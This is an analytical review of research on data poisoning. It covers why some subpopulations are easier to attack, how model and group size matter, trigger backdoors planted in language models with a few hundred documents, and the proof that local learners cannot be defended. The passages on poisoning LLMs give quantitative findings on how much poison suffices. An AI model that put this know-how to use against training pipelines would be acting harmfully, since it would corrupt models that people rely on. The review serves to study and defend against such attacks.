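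An easy attack on an already unreliable model gains the attacker less than the difficulty figures suggest. Rose and colleagues had to discard 9,591 groups, 44% of those they formed, because the model failed on them even without poisoning. Groups that are easy to attack in well-separated datasets are more worrying, because the model works well on those datasets and its users have reason to trust it.

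Separation also matters in attacks on overall accuracy. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that, for theoretical Gaussian data, linear models can resist such attacks without any defence. This requires well-separated classes with little spread and a small range of permitted poison points. A dataset that resists attacks on overall accuracy can still contain a group that is easy to attack.

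### How the rest of the data resists

Rose and colleagues tested whether four quantities predict the difficulty of attacking a group:

- the smallest loss difference between the clean model and a target model that gets at least half of the group wrong
- the clean model's accuracy on the group
- the clean model's loss on the group
- the size of the group

Only the loss difference correlated strongly with attack difficulty, in both the artificial data and the income data. The income experiments covered attacks on 2,736 groups, each formed by applying FeatureMatch to up to three features and keeping only the low-income members.

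The earlier model with a single cut-off at 12 years of schooling shows how the loss difference can reveal which group is easier to poison when the other quantities do not. Suppose the training set has 100 people with each of 13, 14, 15 and 16 years of schooling, all with high incomes, and count each error as a loss of 1. To misclassify the people with 13 years, the model must raise its cut-off by one year, which causes 100 errors. To misclassify those with 16 years, it must raise the cut-off by four years, which causes 400. One poison point can offset at most one error, so by the lower bound the attacker needs at least 100 points for the first group and 400 for the second, even though the groups are the same size and the clean model classifies both perfectly.

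Of the 400 errors, 300 fall on people outside the target group. Their true labels make the attack harder, because each one raises the loss of any model the attacker wants. Clean accuracy and clean loss reflect the group's distance from the decision boundary, but not what surrounds the group. A group can be close to the boundary and still be hard to attack if the model can't misclassify it without misclassifying its neighbours.

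This protection is visible in the artificial data. Groups at the edge of a cloud were easy to attack because the boundary could turn to put them on the wrong side while leaving most other points on the correct side. Attacking one group in the middle of a cloud took over 800 poison points. In another dataset, two groups were about the same size and distance from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but one took half as much poison to attack as the other.

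The attacker's choice of target model can make an easily poisoned group look hard to poison. Rose and colleagues attacked one group with two target models, both of which misclassified all of it. With the target model that had the lower loss on the clean data, 87 poison points were enough to make the poisoned model misclassify half of the group. With the other, it took 647. For example, an attacker might pick a target model that shifts the whole decision boundary when rotating it would be enough. The attack then uses most of its points on changes unrelated to the group, because it tries to match the target model on all inputs.

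### How much the loss difference explains

Some of the correlation is built into the method. Rose and colleagues measured difficulty with an attack whose convergence bound includes the loss difference, and they used the same label-flipped target models for both measurements. A strong correlation therefore partly confirms that the attack behaves as its theory predicts. The lower bound is a better reason to take the result seriously, because it shows that the loss difference also limits every other attack on the same target model.

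The loss difference alone does not determine how many poison points an attack needs. Suya and colleagues attacked overall accuracy on images of the digits 1 and 7, and recorded the clean loss of each target model. One target model had a clean loss of 4,941 and took 5,810 poison points to approach. Another had a clean loss only 6% lower (4,642) but took 45% fewer points (3,206). The lower bound suggests that this is because the number of points also depends on how much each one can contribute, which is the largest loss gap between the models. Some target models allow larger gaps than others.

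A developer can calculate the loss difference with less compute than a full attack requires, because finding good target models takes a few training runs per group, while the attack retrains the model for every poison point. Unlike accuracy, however, the loss difference can't be measured from the clean model alone.

Difficulty, which counts poison points as a share of the whole training set, did not correlate with group size. If every group fell at the same poisoning rate α, a group twice as large would be twice as difficult, and size would correlate strongly with difficulty. The α required must therefore have varied widely, and small groups must often have needed a higher one. Gupta, Rose and colleagues later found that group size does matter in neural networks, but they compared groups at fixed values of α.

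*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* gives an example in which group size may well play a part. Making the model misclassify half of all low-income people who had never married took 1,490 poison points, while doing the same for divorced craft and repair workers took 281. The clean model classified everyone in both groups correctly. The never-married group is much broader, so the poison has more true labels to overcome, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of position.

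### Ambient positivity

The loss difference is abstract, and a developer would rather know which kinds of people are at risk. Rose and colleagues looked for an explanation in the features. Their groups in the income data contain only people with low incomes, so they also considered everyone who fits a group's description, whatever their income. They define the group's ambient positivity as the share of these people who have high incomes. If 50 women with a given job and education have low incomes and 10 have high ones, the ambient positivity is 10/60, or about 17%.

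The attacker wants the model to predict a high income for the 50. The 10 already have that label, so they help the attacker much as poison points would. Difficulty fell as ambient positivity rose in a selection of groups that each made up 1% to 2% of the training set and that the clean model classified perfectly.

The relationship is loose, however. Difficulty still varied widely among groups with an ambient positivity between 0.2 and 0.3 that were again of similar size and perfectly classified. Rose and colleagues give the example of two groups of low-income women in clerical jobs whose descriptions differ only in relationship status. The group recorded as "not in family" has a difficulty of 0.07, and the group recorded as "unmarried" has a difficulty of 0.02. In a training set of 15,682 people, these correspond to about 1,100 and 310 poison points.

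The two groups make up 1.3% and 1.1% of the training set, so size can't explain the gap. The attacks needed about 5.4 and 1.8 poison points for each clean group member. Against a learner that took a majority vote within each group, they would need no more than one. Even the easier attack therefore had to overcome more than the group's own labels, and most of the poison in the harder attack probably went toward overcoming the labels of people outside the group.

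These results don't show that unmarried clerical workers are especially exposed, because with 2,736 groups to choose from, a researcher can expect to find some pairs that look similar but differ greatly in how hard they are to attack. Rose, Suya and Evans ask whether such differences are outliers of their set-up. The dataset was also balanced so that half the people had high incomes, which raises ambient positivity above its real level and probably makes groups like these easier to attack than in the original data.

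### Does this hold for neural networks?

All of these comparisons between groups used linear SVMs. Rose and colleagues point out that many businesses still use simple models. They also suggest that the results may carry over to neural networks, since a network's last layer is often a linear classifier applied to learned features. If those features keep nearby inputs close together and distant inputs apart, the same geometry should apply. But this argument depends on the features staying fixed, and poisoning can change them when all of the network's layers are trained.

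Suya and colleagues tried their attack on small networks, using the same images of 1s and 7s. They aimed to make the network misread every 1, so the "group" was a whole class. At first, accuracy on the 1s fell by less than 2 percentage points, even with more than half as many poison points as clean ones. The attack worked only after they trained on all the data at once instead of in batches, gave every model the same starting parameters, and restricted the poison to real images with wrong labels. It then clearly beat random label flipping. When the attacker didn't know the victim's starting parameters, the attack still beat random flipping on average, but results varied widely from run to run. It remained unstable on convolutional networks.

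A lower bound like the one for linear models does exist for networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, start from the same condition as the KKT attack, that the clean and poison gradients cancel at the target parameters *w*. In logistic regression, no poison point can contribute more than about 0.28 to this cancellation, measured along *w*. If *g* is the average gradient on the clean data at *w*, and ρ is the number of poison points per clean point, then

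$$\rho \;\ge\; \frac{w^{\top} g}{0.28}$$

If the clean data's contribution *w*ᵀ*g* is 0.014, the attacker needs at least 5% poison. Like Suya and colleagues' bound, this threshold divides the clean data's resistance by the most that one poison point can do against it. Lu and colleagues tested their threshold on models from logistic regression to residual networks, and found that attacks could reach a chosen target model only when the amount of poison exceeded it. They studied overall accuracy and didn't compare groups.

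The most extensive later test of how difficulty varies when poisoning neural networks targeted single images rather than groups. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* describes 72,000 attacks on CIFAR-10 with Witches' Brew, each altering 1% of the training images. The researchers first trained 100 clean models and recorded how consistently the models classified each test image correctly during training. Among images of planes, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most consistent images and 94% of the time on the 50 least consistent.

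More poison didn't remove the difference. In a smaller test, raising the share of altered images from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on hard images only from 64% to 73%, while attacks on easy images still succeeded 70% of the time at 0.1%. The finished model's confidence didn't reliably predict success either. Attacks that tried to make the model label planes as birds succeeded 47% of the time on a set of images with an average confidence of 99.85%, and 91% of the time on less consistent images with an average confidence of 99.99%. This agrees with Rose and colleagues' finding that the clean model's performance on a group is a poor predictor of how hard the group is to attack.

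Consistency during training is only a rough guide, however. The contrast above compares the two extremes, and across 200 randomly chosen planes the correlation between consistency and the success of Witches' Brew was only −0.14. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test there, attacks succeeded on 66% of attempts against the most consistent images and 25% against the least consistent. The researchers attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

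They also tried two measures closer to the loss difference. The first is the size of the smallest single gradient step that makes the clean model give the attacker's label. The second applies Lu and colleagues' threshold to the resulting model. Among images of similar consistency, both measures separated easy targets from hard ones better than consistency did, but neither was always reliable. For pictures of horses, the wrong label that was easiest to induce required a larger step, on average, than the hardest one.

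These results make it plausible that resistance from clean data matters in networks too, but results for a single image may not hold for a group, and none of these tests measured the loss difference for natural groups. A more flexible model could also change what contributes to the loss difference. If the model can learn the group as an exception, the neighbours' labels would hardly hinder the attack, and the attacker would mainly have to overcome the group's own true labels.

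## Model size and group size

If a flexible model can learn a group as an exception, larger models should be easier to poison than smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues set out to test this hypothesis. It depends on a model's capacity, the range of functions it can fit, which usually grows with the number of parameters. A linear classifier has little capacity, so training on the true labels of neighbouring groups works against the attack. A large network can bend its boundary around the group and fit the false labels while still classifying the neighbours correctly.

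Gupta and colleagues first illustrated this in two dimensions. They scattered 25 Gaussian clusters of points around the centres of two classes, flipped a fraction of the labels at random as noise, and then poisoned one cluster at α = 2. Logistic regression drew nearly the same line as before, because correctly labelled points in nearby clusters held it in place. A multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) with two layers and 300 units bent its boundary to include the poisoned cluster. The example explains the hypothesis but is little evidence for it, because it shows only one poisoned cluster in one artificial dataset.

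### Training more of the network

Earlier results from Jagielski and colleagues suggested the same. They ran the label-flipping attack on a larger model for three of their datasets. The table gives the average target damage in percentage points for the five worst-hit clusters, with the smaller model's figure first.

| Dataset | Smaller and larger model | Clean accuracy | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
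|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network; VGG-16, all layers trained | 80.3%; 86.3% | 16.3; 29.4 | 32.7; 61.6 | 48.0; 62.7 |
| UTKFace | VGG-16, last layer trained; all layers trained | 84.6%; 96.3% | 9.4; 24.4 | 13.2; 38.5 | 33.5; 43.2 |
| IMDB | BERT, last block and classifier trained; all layers trained | 88.9%; 91.3% | 1.4; 3.5 | 2.9; 12.9 | 6.1; 30.3 |

The attack did more damage to the larger model in all nine comparisons. On the two image datasets, the gap is widest at α = 1 and then narrows, because doubling the poison does little further damage to the larger models. On film reviews, the gap keeps growing, and the worst-hit cluster lost 50.6 points at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn decision boundaries that are more specific to each group.

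Part of the gap could come from higher clean accuracy, since a model that is right more often has more accuracy to lose. But on UTKFace, clean accuracy rose by 12 points while damage at α = 1 rose by 25. Ranking the groups by damage doesn't explain the gap either. On the ten UTKFace groups used to compare optimized attacks, which were not the ten worst-hit, label flipping did nearly three times as much damage to the larger model as to the smaller one at α = 1.

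But the "larger" model doesn't always have more parameters. In the UTKFace and IMDB pairs, both models are the same network, so these pairs compare how much of it the poison can change. The CIFAR-10 models do differ in size, but they also differ in architecture, and only VGG-16 was pretrained on ImageNet.

The collateral damage only partly fits the hypothesis. If a model bends its boundary around a group, its predictions on other inputs should not get worse, yet on UTKFace collateral damage rose from 0.3 to 2.9 points when all layers could change. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at about 1.3 points while target damage nearly doubled. Gupta and colleagues judged their attacks by target damage, so their experiments don't settle this.

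### Comparing several sizes

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on three datasets, relabelling members of one annotated group at a time. For UCI Adult, they used logistic regression and multilayer perceptrons of various depths and widths. For CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments, they used four versions of BERT. For CelebA, where the task is to predict gender, they used three ResNets with 11, 26 and 45 million parameters. The last two columns show how much greater the target damage was for the largest model than for the smallest, averaged over groups.

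| Dataset | Training examples | Models | Extra damage, α = 1 | Extra damage, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | 32,561 | Logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | 269,037 | BERT Tiny, Small and Medium; DistilBERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | 0% | 22% |

These are relative differences. If an attack costs the smallest model 20 points of accuracy, 45% more damage means 29 points.

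The trend has the same direction on all three datasets, but how strong it is is hard to interpret. The gap is largest on UCI Adult, where the smallest model is probably the linear one, so the gap may mostly reflect the difference between a straight boundary and a curved one. On CelebA, quadrupling the number of parameters made no difference at α = 1. The models also differ in ways other than size. For example, DistilBERT learned by imitating a larger BERT, and ResNet-18 uses a simpler building block than the other two ResNets.

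Gupta and colleagues also compared accuracy after the attack. At α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 groups in CivilComments, and the largest model was less accurate than the smallest on six of eight groups in CelebA. A fair coin lands heads at least 21 times in 32 tosses about 5.5% of the time, and at least six times in eight about 14% of the time. This is a strict test of the hypothesis, because larger models usually start with higher clean accuracy. Still, the larger model was at least as accurate as the smaller one on many groups.

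### Small, middle-sized and large groups

The averages hide a strong dependence on group size. Gupta and colleagues found three ranges in CivilComments and CelebA:

- **Small groups** hardly suffered in any model. Average damage to the smallest ones was 4 points in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA, even at high poisoning rates.
- **Middle-sized groups** suffered in some models and not in others. On a group of 314 nontoxic comments that mention Buddhists, the attack did 2 points of damage to BERT Tiny and 82 to BERT Medium.
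- **Large groups** suffered in every model. At α = 2, damage differed between models by only 2 points in CivilComments and 1 in CelebA.

The 80-point gap in the middle range is too large to be chance, since the test set is about half the size of the training set and should hold some 150 comments from this group. But damage didn't simply rise with model size. No two models differed by more than 80 points on this group, so DistilBERT, the largest of the four, did no worse than BERT Medium. The choice of model mattered less for another group of moderate size, the 3,111 toxic comments that mention Black people, where the models differed by at most 22 points. The pattern is less clear on CelebA because only nine groups were large enough to test.

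For CivilComments, Gupta and colleagues formed groups by combining each annotation with the label, so "nontoxic, Buddhist" and "toxic, Buddhist" are separate groups. The five smallest groups in the analysis are all toxic and the nine largest are all nontoxic. A difference between small and large groups could therefore be due to toxicity rather than size.

The label counts give good reason to expect such a difference. The training set has 314 nontoxic comments that mention Buddhists and 40 toxic ones. Attacking the nontoxic group at α = 2 relabels about 209 comments, so that 70% of all comments that mention Buddhists are labeled toxic. A model can fit most of these labels by treating the mention of Buddhists as a sign of toxicity. Attacking the toxic group relabels about 27 comments, which lowers the toxic share from 11% to 4%. To get the remaining toxic comments wrong, the model would have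 to ignore abusive language when it appears next to a mention of Buddhists, even though thousands of other abusive comments are correctly labeled toxic. The smallest groups may therefore have resisted the attack because of their toxicity rather than their size.

CelebA is a partial check, since its groups don't include the label, and its smallest groups were also hard to attack. So group size probably matters, but there is no fixed number of examples below which the attack fails. The smallest CelebA group has 226 training images. The five worst-hit of 100 UTKFace clusters had only 38 on average, yet the larger model lost 38.5 points on them at α = 1. Clusters are easier to attack than annotated groups, but the small network on UCI Adult also lost an average of 21 points on the five worst-hit FeatureMatch groups at α = 1, in a test where every group had 100 members or fewer. Gupta and colleagues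 conclude that attacks on small annotated groups appear infeasible. Their experiments on UCI Adult excluded every group with fewer than 100 training points, so that conclusion holds at most for data such as comments and photographs.

### Why two studies disagree about group size

Rose and colleagues found no significant correlation between a group's size and how hard it is to attack, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups suffer more damage. The two results are compatible because Rose and colleagues fixed the damage at half of the group and counted the poison points needed, while Gupta and colleagues fixed the poisoning rate and measured the damage.

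An attack of difficulty *d* on a group with share γ takes *dn* poison points against γ*n* clean members, where *n* is the size of the clean training set. The attacker therefore needs a poisoning rate of

$$\alpha = \frac{d\,n}{\gamma\,n} = \frac{d}{\gamma}$$

If a group's difficulty does not depend on its size, the required α falls as the group grows. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and two groups each have a difficulty of 0.02, which means that a successful attack on either takes 200 poison points. The attack needs α = 2 for a group of 100 but only α = 0.5 for a group of 400. If both are attacked at α = 1, the small group receives half the poison needed and the large group receives twice what is needed, so the larger group appears more vulnerable.

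The same arithmetic applies to the comments. At α = 2, Gupta and colleagues relabelled about 3,700 comments in a group of 5,541, and damage averaged 79 points over the four models. In the group of 314 they relabelled about 209, and damage averaged 48 points. The larger group took nearly 18 times as many false labels for about 31 more points of damage, so an attacker with a limited number of poisoned comments would often do better to target the smaller group.

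The two studies may still have found different things, because Rose and colleagues attacked linear support vector machines with optimized points, while Gupta and colleagues attacked mostly neural networks with flipped labels. Repeating either experiment with the other's measure would test the explanation directly.

Both results are hard to reconcile with the theory that small groups require the least poison. That theory assumes a locally dependent learner, which decides each group by the labels inside it, so the poison needed to make it misclassify a group is proportional to the group's size. At α = 2, two thirds of the relabelled group's labels are false, so such a learner would get the group wrong whatever its size. The models that withstood the attack must have relied on true labels from outside the group.

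Memorization may also protect small groups. A network with enough spare capacity can fit 27 false labels as 27 separate exceptions and still classify new members correctly. Gupta and colleagues say that the model fails to generalize the poisoned behaviour across these groups. More capacity could therefore help the attack, by letting the model treat the whole group as an exception, or hinder it, by letting the model treat each poison point as a separate exception. BERT Tiny withstood the attack on 314 comments but BERT Medium did not, so much larger models might also fail on the smallest groups. The experiments didn't test this, because their largest models had only tens of millions of parameters.

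### Triggers in larger models

Researchers have since studied poisoning in models hundreds of times larger, but mostly with triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset).

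This result should not carry over to natural groups. A trigger is a phrase that rarely occurs in clean text, so adding clean text adds almost nothing that contradicts the poison. A natural group, however, grows with the dataset. If a group makes up 0.1% of the data, a million examples include 1,000 members and 20 million include 20,000. With 250 poison points, α is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. A larger model might learn from fewer poison points, but it would also train on far more correctly labeled group members.

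Even for triggers, a constant number of poisoned examples isn't always enough. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to plant a more complicated behaviour that would survive several later stages of training. When the poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the text, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

Model size itself still seems to help the attacker. *Gaperon* (2025) describes three language models with harmless triggers planted in their training text, and the triggers worked more reliably the larger the model was.

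Adding clean data can even make a backdoor trigger more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a fixed set of poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but planted a backdoor when researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples links the unwanted behaviour to the task, and the clean examples teach it to link the behaviour to the trigger instead. If the target is a natural group, clean examples from outside the group might help the attacker in the same way, while clean examples from inside it would contradict the poison, but nobody appears to have tested this.

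*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured overall damage instead. The relative loss of quality on clean text followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share of the training text. Both *C* and *a* rose with model size. A higher *C* means more damage, but because ε is below 1, a higher *a* means less damage when poison is scarce. Larger models could therefore be more fragile than smaller ones under heavy poisoning but less so under light poisoning.

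### Larger models without triggers

None of this work repeats Gupta and colleagues' comparison of annotated groups on larger models, but a few studies test poisoning without a trigger. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One of their three datasets contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and they tested the models on 50 other questions about him, which are unseen members of a natural group. Larger models were generally more susceptible, though the Gemma 2 series probably showed the opposite trend, and the evidence was inconclusive for the dataset that planted a trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise reports that poisoning aimed at 30 public figures worked for more of them in a 27-billion-parameter model than in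 smaller ones.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found no such trend. They targeted one task, such as writing a poem from a title, and added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones so that the model would include a chosen name, place, animal or year in its answers. Across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the chosen content appeared in 38.8% of the poems on average and in under 0.5% of answers to other tasks. After they controlled for attack design, the rank correlation between model size and attack success was 0.05, which isn't statistically significant.

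That is weaker evidence against an effect of size than it seems, because differences between model families can hide such an effect. On the poem task, average success rose with size in the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families and fell slightly in Gemma 2. In Qwen 2 it rose from 30% at the smallest size to 52% at 14 billion parameters, then dipped to 48% at 32 billion. Twelve models are too few to conclude with confidence either that size matters or that it doesn't.

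Sun and colleagues also found that training every parameter made the attack much weaker. It succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with 43.1% with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. Jagielski and colleagues had found that the attack grew stronger when they trained more of the network. Sun and colleagues think that full training dilutes the poison, but they also trained with a learning rate ten times lower than for LoRA, which could explain much of the difference.

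In both the Biden questions and the poems, the clean data came from other sources or other tasks, so the attacker had few or no true examples from the group to overcome. A subpopulation attack usually has many. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) included true examples in *Layer of Truth*. They further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on true and false statements about 52 facts, in many different wordings. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when a tenth of the statements were false (α = 0.11), and 27% to 33% of the time when true and false statements were equal in number (α = 1). At α = 9, models of every size preferred it more than 55% of the time.

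The amount of poison relative to the truth mattered far more than a fourteenfold difference in model size. But the training text contained only these facts, so the experiment can't show whether a larger model would better isolate the false ones from everything else it had learned. Churina and colleagues also found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones under the same exposure.

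## The argument that local learners cannot be defended

If a learner bases its prediction for each group only on the training labels in that group, an attacker who adds more labels than the group already has controls the prediction. Jagielski and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem and concluded that, under some assumptions, nobody can defend against subpopulation attacks. The proof is short, but it is harder to establish whether its assumptions fit real models.

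### The theorem

The theorem assumes that every input belongs to one of *k* non-overlapping groups and that the learner can tell which one. Labels are 0 or 1, and all members of a group have the same probability of label 1, so the most accurate classifier gives the whole group its more likely label. The learner therefore only has to choose one label for each group. It is locally dependent if that choice depends only on the training labels inside the group. The theorem also assumes that the learner minimizes errors on its training data, which here means taking a majority vote within each group.

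The theorem makes two claims about a training set of *n* examples:

- There is an attack with at most *n*/*k* poison points after which every such learner returns the same classifier as before with probability below 1/2.
- If the smallest group has share γ, an attack with fewer than 2γ*n* points is enough, with probability at least 1 − e^(−γ*n*/2).

The attacker picks the group with the fewest training examples and adds copies of those examples with flipped labels. Since *k* groups share *n* examples, the smallest has at most *n*/*k*. With 100 groups and 10,000 examples, the attack needs at most about 100 added points, or 1% of the training set. The limit of 2γ*n* is more useful when groups differ in size. If 1,000 examples come from five groups and the smallest has a share of γ = 1%, *n*/*k* is 200 but 2γ*n* is 20.

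The exact number of points the attacker must poison depends on how far the group's labels agree. If *a* points have the more common label and *b* have the other, the attacker must add *a* − *b* + 1 points to change the majority. An attacker who can change existing labels needs to change only about half as many, because each change reduces the difference between the two counts by two.

| Labels in a group of 100 | Points to add | Or labels to change |
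|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 101 | 51 |
| 90 and 10 | 81 | 41 |
| 60 and 40 | 21 | 11 |

In this model, ruining the predictions for a group with uniform labels takes slightly more poison points than the group has members. An attacker who adds 1% to the training set can therefore ruin the predictions for only about 1% of inputs, but can choose which inputs to target.

### Two worlds with the same data

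The theorem covers only majority votes, but the idea behind it applies to any rule that uses only the labels inside the group. Suppose the training set contains 90 zeros and 90 ones for some group. The genuine labels could be 90 zeros and 10 ones, with 80 ones added by the attacker, or 10 zeros and 90 ones, with 80 zeros added. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it must answer 0 with the same probability *r*. It is then wrong with probability 1 − *r* in the first case and *r* in the second, so in at least one case it is wrong with probability at least 1/2. The wrong answer reduces accuracy on the group from 90% to 10%.

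Deleting suspicious points before training doesn't help, because the deletion rule also receives the same data in both worlds. Removing 80 ones would undo the attack in one world but make it succeed in the other.

The attacked data may also look like honest data. If the attacker adds 800 ones to a group with 90 zeros and 10 ones, the training set holds 90 zeros and 810 ones, just as it would for an honest group of 900 people, 90% of them with label 1. A rule that resists the attack by answering 0 would lower accuracy on honest data, because it would be wrong about 90% of that honest group.

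The loss of accuracy is much smaller when the attacker adds only the 81 points needed to change the majority. The data then contain 90 zeros and 91 ones, and in an honest group with those proportions, answering 0 instead of 1 raises the error rate by less than one percentage point. A developer who expects most honest groups to have lopsided labels could therefore treat a near-even split as a warning sign with little loss of accuracy, though this would not identify the false labels.

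### Mistakes in the proofs

In their proof, Jagielski and colleagues copy every example in the smallest group with its label flipped and state that this flips the learner's decision, but it produces a tie. For example, a group with 90 zeros and 10 ones gains 10 zeros and 90 ones, which makes 100 of each. A learner that breaks ties at random then keeps its original answer with probability exactly 1/2, not less, and one that breaks ties towards the original label is unaffected.

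An easy repair is to have the attacker add *a* − *b* + 1 points, all with the less common label. This is no more than the group's size if at least one genuine label disagrees with the rest, and one more than its size if none does, so the limit in the theorem should be *n*/*k* + 1. The proof first invokes the two-worlds argument, which needs only a tie, and then switches to the majority vote, which needs one more point.

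There is also a mistake in the claim about 2γ*n* points, which depends on the chance that the smallest group has more than twice its expected number of examples. With μ = γ*n* for the expected number, *X* for the actual number and *t* for the relative excess, the standard Chernoff bound is

$$\Pr[X > (1+t)\mu] \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2\mu}{2+t}\right)$$

Jagielski and colleagues print 2*t* instead of 2 + *t* in the denominator of their bound. For *t* = 1 this gives e^(−μ/2) instead of the standard e^(−μ/3). In their example, with *n* = 1,000 and γ = 0.01, they report that 20 points suffice with probability above 99.3%, while the standard bound guarantees only about 96.4%. The exact probability is about 99.8%, so the reported figure is true even though the formula doesn't justify it. The formula fails for larger groups. With *n* = 4,000 and the same γ, the chance of exceeding twice the expected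 number is about three times what the formula allows, though both are below one in 100 million.

Gupta and colleagues extended the theorem to attackers who relabel examples, and to every group instead of only the smallest. In their version, relabelling 2γ*n* examples succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−9γ*n*/5). But a group with share γ has only about γ*n* examples, so 2γ*n* is usually more than the whole group. The number is this large because the proof covers training sets in which the group is up to four times its expected size. Relabelling just over half of the group is enough, and an attacker who can edit the labels can count the group's examples to find that number.

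Their definition of a local learner also includes learners that are not vulnerable. It requires the distribution of predictions for any training example to be within a distance δ of the distribution for its whole group. Gupta and colleagues write that δ = 0 gives back the original definition, but a learner that gives every input the most common label in the training set also has δ = 0, and poisoning one small group would not change its answers. A vulnerable learner has to treat the group as a unit and ignore the labels elsewhere. Their definition requires only the first, and their proof adds the second by assuming that the learner can choose each group's label separately.

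### Why a learner would rely on so few labels

A model that ignored small groups of training examples with unusual labels would be harder to poison. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it would also be less accurate, because natural data are long-tailed, meaning they contain a few common groups and many rare ones. Photographs of birds, for example, differ in species, viewpoint and background, and many combinations occur only once in a training set.

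Some of these single examples come from groups with a share of about 1/*n*, so the model is likely to meet another member among the next *n* inputs. Others are oddities that will practically never recur. The learner cannot tell the two apart from one example. Fitting the label of an oddity does almost no harm, while ignoring the label of a recurring group causes errors, so the best policy is to fit both. Feldman proves that, with correct labels and no way to infer a group's label from other groups,

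$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau \times (\text{single examples not fitted})$$

where τ is the expected share of a group that has exactly one example in the training set:

$$\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2(1-\gamma)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\gamma(1-\gamma)^{n-1}]}$$

The averages are over the possible shares γ of a group. Feldman works through the case of 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and τ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten classes, a learner that guesses on these groups is wrong 90% of the time, which adds about 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, to its error. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%. But if no groups have a share near 1/*n*, ignoring single examples adds almost no error.

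Rare groups are therefore easy to poison for the same reason that ignoring them hurts accuracy. If a group has one genuine example, an attacker needs only two poison points to change its majority label. Feldman's argument also applies to wrong labels. The learner should still fit a single mislabeled example if nothing else in the data suggests a better label.

The argument does not justify relying only on local labels in larger groups. Feldman notes that when a mislabelled example's group contains many correctly labelled examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm. Most experiments on subpopulation attacks targeted these larger groups, with dozens to thousands of members. Feldman's theory also offers little guidance on how strongly a model should weigh labels from other groups when they are informative, because his main results concern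 cases where they aren't.

For continuous data such as photographs, Feldman assumes that a learner's prediction for one member of a group is correlated with its predictions for the others. He argues that this holds for nearest-neighbour methods, and shows that it holds for linear classifiers in many dimensions if the groups are sufficiently unrelated. He expects deep networks to behave similarly but does not prove it.

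Jagielski and colleagues cite another result, by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, that certain wide, shallow networks also label whole clusters uniformly when label noise is not too high. Li and colleagues set out to show that such networks are robust to wrong labels. The two conclusions are compatible because a majority vote withstands any minority of false labels but fails completely once they are the majority.

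### Limiting each example's influence

Differential privacy, a method of protecting the people in a training set, limits how much any one example can change the model. Training is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Applying this limit once for each of *m* poison points gives

$$\Pr[\text{right label after the attack}] \ge e^{-m\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{right label before}]$$

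With ε = 0.01 and 50 poison points, a correct prediction keeps at least about 61% of its original probability.

The same limit applies to honest examples. Suppose a group has 50 members in the training data, and without them the model would only guess the group's label, with a 50% chance of being wrong. Adding them can reduce that chance by at most the same factor, to about 30%. Accuracy on the group is then at most about 70% before any attack, and the accuracy guaranteed after the attack is at most about 42%. Raising ε to 1 would let the model learn the group properly, but the factor for 50 poison points would fall to e⁻⁵⁰, which guarantees practically nothing. Privacy might still weaken real attacks at such settings, since the guarantee describes the worst case.

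Feldman uses this limit to explain why private models are less accurate. He cites an experiment by Papernot and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Carlini and colleagues found that the examples a private model gets wrong are mostly outliers or unusual members of their class. A developer who used differential privacy to protect a small group could therefore harm that group even if no one attacked the model.

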